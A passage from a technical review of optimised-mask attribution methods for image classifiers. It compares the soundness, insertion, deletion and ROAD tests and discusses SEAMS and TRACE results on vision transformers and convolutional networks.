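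The masks come from a method that replaces removed pixels with those of a random training image. This makes the search harder because the kept pixels have to outweigh those of another picture. Gupta and colleagues used ResNet50 to compare this method with older ones on 1,000 pictures from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, standard settings | 0.84 | 0.84 |
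| The same with a full-resolution mask | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| The same with a tenth of the smoothness penalty | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| The same with grey as the replacement | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random map | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Coarse masks and smoothness penalties make it much harder to support a wrong label but only slightly harder to support the right one. Soundness is not very informative by itself, though, since a random map scores 0.69 on it.

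A method can also get good soundness by never searching for a mask that supports a wrong label. The masker of Phang and colleagues returns the same mask for every label. When Gupta and colleagues made their own method do the same, its soundness rose sharply and its completeness did not fall. So they also measured completeness on the less likely labels alone, where Phang's masker and the modified version of their own method both did badly.

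On CIFAR-10, the size of the benefit depended on the test. When Gupta and colleagues checked only the two most likely labels, the strongest smoothness penalty raised soundness from 0.17 to 0.57, while completeness fell from 0.92 to 0.77. In another test, which kept between 20% and 60% of the pixels, the same penalty raised soundness only from 0.10 to 0.19, while completeness fell from 0.99 to 0.80. The starting score of 0.10 is the lowest possible, because this test counts any probability below 0.1 as 0.1. So for nearly every image, the method must have found a mask that made the classifier almost certain of some wrong label.

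### Why smoothness helps even in a linear score

The argument also applies to inputs other than photographs. Suppose a linear score adds up 10,000 features, of which 6,000 contribute 1 each and 4,000 contribute −1 each. The total is 2,000, so the classifier answers "yes". A free mask that keeps only 500 of the negative features gives a score of −500, which supports "no".

If the features are shuffled and a mask must keep 500 in a row, a typical run contains about 300 positive and 200 negative features. Its score is then about 100, with a standard deviation of about 21. The chance that any of the 9,501 possible runs has a negative score is at most a few per cent, so such a mask can hardly ever support "no".

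Gupta and colleagues proved a general version. If the input has norm 1, d features and a score at least γ away from zero, runs of length proportional to log(d)/γ² are enough to support the right answer and, with high probability, rule out the wrong one. The proof depends on the shuffling, which makes every long run a fair sample of the whole input. A patch of a photograph is not a fair sample and may hold real evidence for another class.

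### Whether an adversarial mask still tells the truth

Defenders of free masks can reply that an adversarial mask accurately shows what the model responds to, because the classifier does give the masked image that score. Fong and Vedaldi accept that artifacts explain part of a network's behaviour, and Gupta and colleagues add that what looks like an artifact to a person may affect the network's output.

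The reply is right when the odd pattern is in the input. Fong and Vedaldi added faint adversarial noise to photographs so that a network mislabelled them, then computed deletion masks for the wrong label. A tidy mask over the object would have been the wrong explanation, because the noise caused the label. The masks looked abnormal, and a second network could tell them from the masks of clean photographs with 93.6% accuracy. Applying the masks to the altered photographs restored the network's original label in 40.6% of 5,000 cases.

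The reply fails when the pattern is only in the mask. Stripes that appear after masking a clear sky show that the classifier responds to stripes, but they cannot explain its score for the original sky, which had none. Changing the replacement pixels or shifting the mask slightly helps distinguish patterns in the image from patterns only in the mask, because a pattern that depends on the contrast between kept and removed pixels should then lose its effect. The test is imperfect because a mask shifted by three pixels also misses a real wire one pixel wide.

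A truthful mask can also have low soundness. If a picture shows both a cat and a dog, hiding the cat may raise the dog's softmax probability from 0.114 to 0.665, as in the earlier example. If a dog mask averaged 0.665, its soundness would be only 0.17, although the dog is there. Gupta and colleagues limit their definition to images with a single label and leave open how to extend it. They recommend soundness as a sanity check, not as proof that a method is safe to use.

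The soundness score reveals little for the squared objective. If the classifier gives "frog" a probability near zero, the best squared mask for "frog" must also keep that probability near zero, so the mask will rarely support the wrong label. The mask for "bird" can still reach its 0.99 through a pattern that the mask itself creates. A more useful check is to search the same family of masks, with the same budget and replacement, for one that raises the score of a class the classifier rejected.

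## Tests of optimised masks

A mask can produce a small squared output change and still be a poor attribution, so researchers also evaluate masks with tests other than the objective. In most of these tests, they rank the pixels by mask value, remove or restore them in that order, and record the class score as the pixels change.

### Insertion, deletion and ROAD

The insertion test starts with every pixel replaced by a neutral value, such as grey, and restores the original pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest. The score is the area under the curve of the class probability, and a high score means that restoring a few top-ranked pixels is enough to raise the probability. The deletion test starts from the full picture and replaces the highest-ranked pixels first, so a low score is better. Both tests come from the 2018 paper on RISE, a method that builds a saliency map from thousands of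 random masks.

The ranking that is best for restoring features may not be best for removing them. An example is the earlier three-feature score, the larger of 0.6x_A and x_B x_C, with all features equal to 1 and zero as the replacement. The table gives the average score over the steps with one and two features restored or removed.

| Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
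|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B, A, C | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The insertion test favours starting with A, which works alone. The deletion test favours removing B first, which breaks the pair, and then A. No ranking can win both tests, even one written by someone who knows the function perfectly.

Some papers also use "deletion" for removing the lowest-ranked pixels first, so a higher area is better. This is insertion in reverse, because removing the bottom 80% of pixels leaves the same picture as restoring the top 20%. If both tests replace missing pixels in the same way, they score the same pictures except at the ends of the range, so winning both is hardly more evidence than winning one.

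All these tests assume that the replacement removes information without adding any. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features where setting one to zero cuts a classifier's accuracy from 100% to 50%. The altered points land where the classifier had no training data and its boundary is arbitrary, so the feature looks decisive whether or not it is. The tests also assume that every size of selection matters equally and that the map ranks every pixel, although a nearly binary mask has many ties.

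Retraining the classifier on masked pictures would bring them within its training distribution, but the shape of the mask can then reveal the class. Qin and colleagues describe a method that trains a feature selector together with a new classifier. The new classifier reached 72% accuracy from a single pixel in an irrelevant part of the image, because the selector had encoded the class in the pixel's position.

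ROAD keeps the original classifier and changes what replaces the removed pixels. It fills each one by interpolating from its neighbours and adding some noise, which hides the outline of the mask and avoids flat patches. This relies on the neighbours providing a plausible fill without restoring the evidence that was removed. Qin and colleagues object that filling gaps from adjacent pixels does not work when very few pixels remain. ROAD can remove pixels from either end of the ranking, or keep a fixed share such as the top 10%.

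### How SEAMS builds a mask

The closest recent method to the optimal multiplier is SEAMS, which Trędowicz and colleagues published in July 2026. Each pixel has a free number ℓ, and a smooth function called softplus turns it into a positive number u. The mask is

M = min(1, α · u / mean(u)),

where the budget α, between 0 and 1, is learned along with the mask. Suppose four pixels have u values of 7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with a mean of 2, and α is 0.5. Scaling gives 1.75, 0.125, 0.075 and 0.05, and the first value is then cut to 1. The average mask value is 0.31, so α is an upper limit on the average and need not equal it. Raising one pixel's u lowers the scaled values of all the others, and this competition usually makes the finished masks almost binary.

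SEAMS minimises

E[‖g(A(x̃)) − g(x)‖²] + λα,

where g is the output to preserve, x̃ is the masked picture, A is a random alteration and λ is 2. If g is the class probability, this is the squared objective with a penalty on the budget instead of on the sum of the mask entries. If g is an internal description of the image, the bars denote the length of a difference between two lists of numbers.

Trędowicz and colleagues keep λ at 2 for every g. On ten images with ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, the budget averaged 1.7% when g was the class probability and 8.6% when g was the network's summary of the whole image. We cannot conclude that the summary depends on five times as many pixels, because the two squared differences have different scales and λ was not adjusted for this.

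The masked picture has three parts:

x̃ = M ⊙ x + D ⊙ x_dist + (1 − M − D) ⊙ x_blur, with D = min(1 − M, α).

Here x_blur is a heavily blurred copy of the picture. The distractor, x_dist, is another copy that SEAMS rotates by any angle, swirls, recolours and partly covers with grey rectangles. It is meant to stop the mask from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring.

But the budget also sets the distractor's share of each removed pixel. α starts at 0.25, so a removed pixel is at first one quarter distractor and three quarters blur. With ViT-B/16, a larger transformer, α ended at about 0.015 on average when SEAMS preserved the class probability. A removed pixel is then about 98.5% blur, so the distractor can have little effect.

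The finished masks depend on the blur. On ten images, the class probability averaged 0.934 when a blurred copy filled the removed part and 0.682 when grey did. Switching from blur to grey lowered it from 0.93 to 0.34 for a spaniel and from 1.00 to 0.26 for a coucal, a type of bird. Trędowicz and colleagues accept that their masks are sufficient only in combination with the fill. Even when a mask keeps only 1.5% of a picture, the classifier also receives the blurred colours and layout of the rest.

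Before scoring the masked picture, SEAMS crops it, rotates it by up to 25 degrees, and randomly blurs, recolours or mirrors it. Each step averages over four such pictures. The alterations serve the same purpose as Fong and Vedaldi's random shifts, but are much stronger. They also change the objective, because the target g(x) comes from the unaltered original. Even a mask that keeps everything usually has some error, since cropping and rotating the original slightly changes its score.

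### Results on vision transformers

Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with nine other methods on ImageNet pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. Each SEAMS map was the median of three masks from separate runs of 500 steps. These are some of the results for ViT-B/16, based on the class probability in per cent:

| Method | Mean colour, lowest-ranked removed first (higher is better) | ROAD, top 10% kept (higher is better) | ROAD, lowest-ranked removed first (higher is better) | ROAD, highest-ranked removed first (lower is better) |
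|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 74.2 | 80.2 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 56.4 | 76.7 | 64.7 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 42.8 | 76.2 | 27.4 |
| LeGrad | 56.4 | 26.0 | 71.3 | 23.2 |
| Extremal perturbations | 55.7 | 23.7 | 70.4 | 44.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 51.0 | 83.1 | 51.2 |
| Gradient times input | 41.7 | 27.5 | 79.6 | 55.1 |

SEAMS has its largest lead when 10% of the pixels remain. It scores 74.2%, while DAVE, which multiplies the image by averaged transformer weights, scores 56.4%. When 20% remain, SEAMS scores 80.2% and integrated gradients 75.3%. On DeiT-III-B/16, a transformer of nearly the same design, the corresponding scores are 83.2% and 79.0%, and the difference is not statistically significant.

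Integrated gradients beats SEAMS on ViT-B/16 over the whole range of sizes. SEAMS reaches the original probability with about 20% of the pixels and then stays level. Integrated gradients also gives negative values to evidence against the class, so removing the pixels it ranks lowest can raise the probability above the original. Such a rise improves the score on this test, although the squared objective penalises it as an error.

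SEAMS does much worse when ROAD removes the highest-ranked pixels first. LeGrad, another method for transformers, lowers the probability far more, as does iGOS++, a successor to I-GOS that optimises both the kept and the removed part. We should expect this from a preservation mask. In a picture of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to keep one or a few strawberries, as in the earlier seal photograph, and when those are deleted the others still support the label.

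The lead was also smaller on retinal photographs of premature babies, which Trędowicz and colleagues scored with a convolutional network. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first gave 65.9 for SEAMS and 62.8 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The difference was not significant.

The three runs needed for each SEAMS map took 49 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 22 seconds for iGOS++ and about one second for DAVE or integrated gradients. A single mask with 2,000 steps took about 40 seconds on a different card.

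### Fifty steps can beat five hundred

To see whether all this computation was necessary, Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the tests on 100 images with shorter runs.

| Steps | Seconds per image | Mean colour, lowest-ranked removed first | ROAD, top 10% kept | ROAD, top 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9 | 64.9 | 79.6 | 83.4 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 66.5 | 79.7 | 83.9 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 68.5 | 79.6 | 82.7 |
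| 500 | 49.4 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 80.1 |

Running the optimiser for 500 steps instead of 50 lowers the score with 10% of the pixels from 79.6 to 73.1. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, and a sparser mask ranks fewer pixels.

This effect can be large. If the average mask value is 0.015, as in the budgets above, at most 3% of the pixels can have a value of 0.5 or more. A test that keeps 10% of the pixels must then take at least 70% of them from pixels that the mask mostly removed. Nothing in the search favours a useful order among these, because it optimises for a mask that works without them. The 0.015 average comes from runs of 2,000 steps, and masks after 500 steps are probably larger, but the same problem applies to any mask much smaller than the test's selection.

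The result on the mean-colour test moved the other way, from 64.9 to 68.3, so the best number of steps depends on the test. A user who wants a small sufficient region should judge the mask at its own size. For a ranking, it makes more sense to stop early or to combine masks of several sizes, as extremal perturbations do.

### When the test repeats the objective

SEAMS selects a few pixels that keep the class probability steady, and the 10% test measures whether a few pixels keep it high. The two replace the other pixels differently, and SEAMS also penalises increases in the probability, but they are close enough to give SEAMS an advantage over methods that never optimised anything similar. Much of SEAMS's lead in this test may therefore show only that its optimisation works. Macdonald and colleagues' rate-distortion test had the same weakness.

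Trędowicz and colleagues addressed part of this problem by scoring masks on a network that was not used to make them. They used ViT-S/16 and the small convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny, kept 10% of the pixels, and replaced the rest with ROAD's fill.

| Map | Probability on ViT-S/16 | Probability on ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS, optimised on ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| SEAMS, optimised on ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
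| Randomly scattered pixels | 51.6% | 43.9% |
| Box in the centre | 13.5% | 17.4% |

The masks keep most of their effect when applied to the other network, so their scores do not come mainly from quirks of the network that produced them. On ViT-S/16, the masks made for ConvNeXt-Tiny did slightly better than those made for ViT-S/16 itself.

The random pixels are a bigger problem for the test, because they contain no information about either classifier yet come within about seven points of SEAMS's own masks on ViT-S/16. ROAD can rebuild much of a photograph from evenly scattered pixels, but it cannot extend a central box to the edges. The 10% test therefore favours scattered selections over compact ones. This may partly explain why extremal perturbations, whose masks are smooth by design, score low. The bias may also help SEAMS, because its maps can resemble the output of an edge detector,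 and pixels on both sides of an edge are useful for interpolation. At 20%, the random pixels fall further behind SEAMS on ViT-S/16, scoring 66.1% against 81.3%.

Sahoo and colleagues showed that a test can fail badly when someone optimises it directly. They used Dabkowski and Gal's crop metric, which rewards small rectangles to which the classifier gives a high class probability, and tried every rectangle on a 10 by 10 grid over each of 3,304 ImageNet pictures. The best rectangles had a median score of −2.27 (lower is better), compared with −1.26 for SMUG, Sahoo and colleagues' own method, and −0.34 for boxes that people had drawn around the objects. The best rectangles covered 8.9% of the picture on average.

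One picture shows why such a box need not explain the score. The picture contains a large cat and a quarter-size copy of it on a white background. The classifier gives the pair a probability of 0.84, the large cat alone 0.83 and the small cat alone 0.15. The large cat supplies the evidence, and both SMUG and integrated gradients mark it. The exhaustive search chooses the small cat, because the metric enlarges the crop before scoring it, which makes the small cat large.

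The squared objective would correctly favour keeping the large cat in this picture unless its size penalty were very strong. With white as the replacement, keeping the large cat gives a squared change of 0.0001, and keeping the small one gives 0.48. The crop metric measures whether a region contains a recognisable object, not whether the region produced the original score.

### Stability across seeds and architectures

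If two runs of a method give very different masks for the same image, a user cannot trust either. Trędowicz and colleagues ran SEAMS with five random seeds per image. When SEAMS preserved the class probability, the average correlation between masks was 0.84 on both ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. Across all the outputs they tried, the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.87. The overlap between two masks, divided by the area they cover together, averaged about 0.6 for the class probability. Two masks of equal size with this ratio share roughly three quarters of their pixels.

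This is good agreement, but it does not show that the search found the best mask. Every run of the published algorithm starts from the same uniform mask, so the seeds change only the distractors, blurs and other random alterations. On the three-feature score, runs that all start at 0.2 would agree perfectly on the worse mask.

The correlation between the two architectures was only 0.27 to 0.33, and the overlap was about 0.12. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the networks use different evidence, which may be true, but their transfer test suggests another explanation. If each network's masks also work on the other, both networks can use either set of pixels. The masks may then differ because the picture contains more evidence than either network needs, as with the OR score, where two equally good masks can have no features in common.

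The correlation of 0.27 between the two trained networks' masks is also close to what the picture alone can produce. When Trędowicz and colleagues replaced all of a network's learned weights with random ones and ran SEAMS again, the new masks still had a correlation of 0.28 with the old. Their overlap was only 0.04, about a third of the overlap between the two trained networks' masks, so the masks do depend strongly on what a network has learned.

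### Thirteen methods on eight classifiers

The ranking of methods also changes with the architecture. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and eight classifiers, including a convolutional network and several kinds of transformer. None of the 13 optimises a mask, so the study doesn't show how SEAMS would rank, but it tests the measures that people use to rank such methods.

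The test was the pointing game, with a box around the object as the target. Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients, scored 0.98 on the convolutional network ResNet50 and 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that takes less computation. A random point scores about 0.61. The rankings of the methods on any two classifiers had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

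The results of Trędowicz and colleagues fit this pattern. SmoothGrad had the lowest mean-colour score of all the methods on ViT-B/16 but came second on retina photographs with a convolutional network. The second test changed the images as well as the architecture, however. Their full comparison on ImageNet covers only two very similar transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, so SEAMS's lead there is weak evidence about other architectures.

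The pointing game also makes the maps look more accurate than they are. Grad-CAM got a perfect score on three of the eight classifiers. But when Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of a map's total brightness that lies within the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on those three, and no method they measured this way exceeded 0.60 on any classifier. A spread-out map with its peak near the middle can score well in the pointing game because the objects are mostly large and central.

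Another measure, faithfulness correlation, is closer to the tests of SEAMS because it depends on the classifier's output. Each trial replaces 224 randomly chosen input values and compares the fall in the score with the sum of the attributions for those values. Faithfulness correlation is the correlation between the two over 20 trials per image. The averages for all methods and classifiers were between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no evidence that any method was better than another (p = 0.57).

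This may not conflict with the large differences that Trędowicz and colleagues found, because the two designs differ greatly. ROAD removes up to 90% of the pixels in ranked order, whereas the 224 values here are chosen at random and make up less than half a per cent of the picture, so most trials barely affect the score. Twenty trials are also very few. If the attributions were unrelated to the drops in score, a correlation from 20 trials would typically differ from zero by about 0.23, which is the spread that Nishankar and colleagues report between images.

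That noise should shrink to less than 0.01 when one averages over 1,000 images, so some of the averages are further from zero than chance explains. But no method does well consistently across the classifiers. Nishankar and colleagues also removed the signs of all attributions before testing them, so evidence against a class counted as evidence for it. This may have lowered the scores of integrated gradients and gradient times input, but Grad-CAM, which has no negative values, also scored near zero. They rightly limit their conclusion to these standard settings. Their result casts doubt on this test and leaves open whether others, such as ROAD, can separate the methods.

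### Starting the search from a better set

SEAMS always starts from the same mask, so its experiments do not show how much the starting point matters. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this question. Its method divides an image into regions (64 in the classification experiments) and ranks them with a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most. In the three-feature example, a greedy search would take A and miss the pair B and C.

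TRACE, the main method in the paper, looks for a good set before any ranking begins. It works in rounds:

1. Draw many random sets of exactly k regions and run the classifier on each.
2. Keep the sets with the highest scores.
3. Make the regions in those sets more likely in the next round.

The best set found can serve as a finished mask. To produce a full ranking, TRACE orders the regions within the set, keeps the top ones, and continues the greedy search from there. An alternative, CoPAIR, merges the regions into larger groups and tries pairs of groups, which can also find evidence that works only in combination.

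On correctly classified pictures, starting the greedy search from TRACE's set raised its insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 for the transformer version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. For the standard network ResNet-101, the score rose only from 0.841 to 0.848. The deletion score got worse for ResNet-101, from 0.130 to 0.142, and for a convolutional version of CLIP, from 0.046 to 0.072, although the latter's insertion score improved from 0.668 to 0.685. The same conflict appears in the three-feature table, and SEAMS also did best on keeping pixels and worse on removing them. The conflict did not appear when Gu and colleagues explained Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers about which objects a picture contains. For that language model, TRACE slightly improved both scores.

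With TRACE's start, the whole procedure achieved these gains using about a tenth fewer runs of the two convolutional networks than the greedy search alone. So even a strong search can miss better sets because of where it begins, and repeating it from the same start would not reveal the problem. A similar experiment with SEAMS would vary the initial mask as well as the seed.

Gu and colleagues also used TRACE's sets directly as masks to correct wrong answers. One mask per picture corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers by Qwen2.5-VL-3B (94%). For iGOS++, they tried masks of many sizes along its ranking, and these corrected 73%. TRACE's search is therefore good at finding masked pictures that produce the right answer, but it chooses masks by running the same model on them, so the test again measures nearly the same thing as the search objective. A high correction rate does not establish that the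 hidden regions caused the original mistake. A soundness check with a wrong answer as the target would show how easily masks of the same size can produce any answer.
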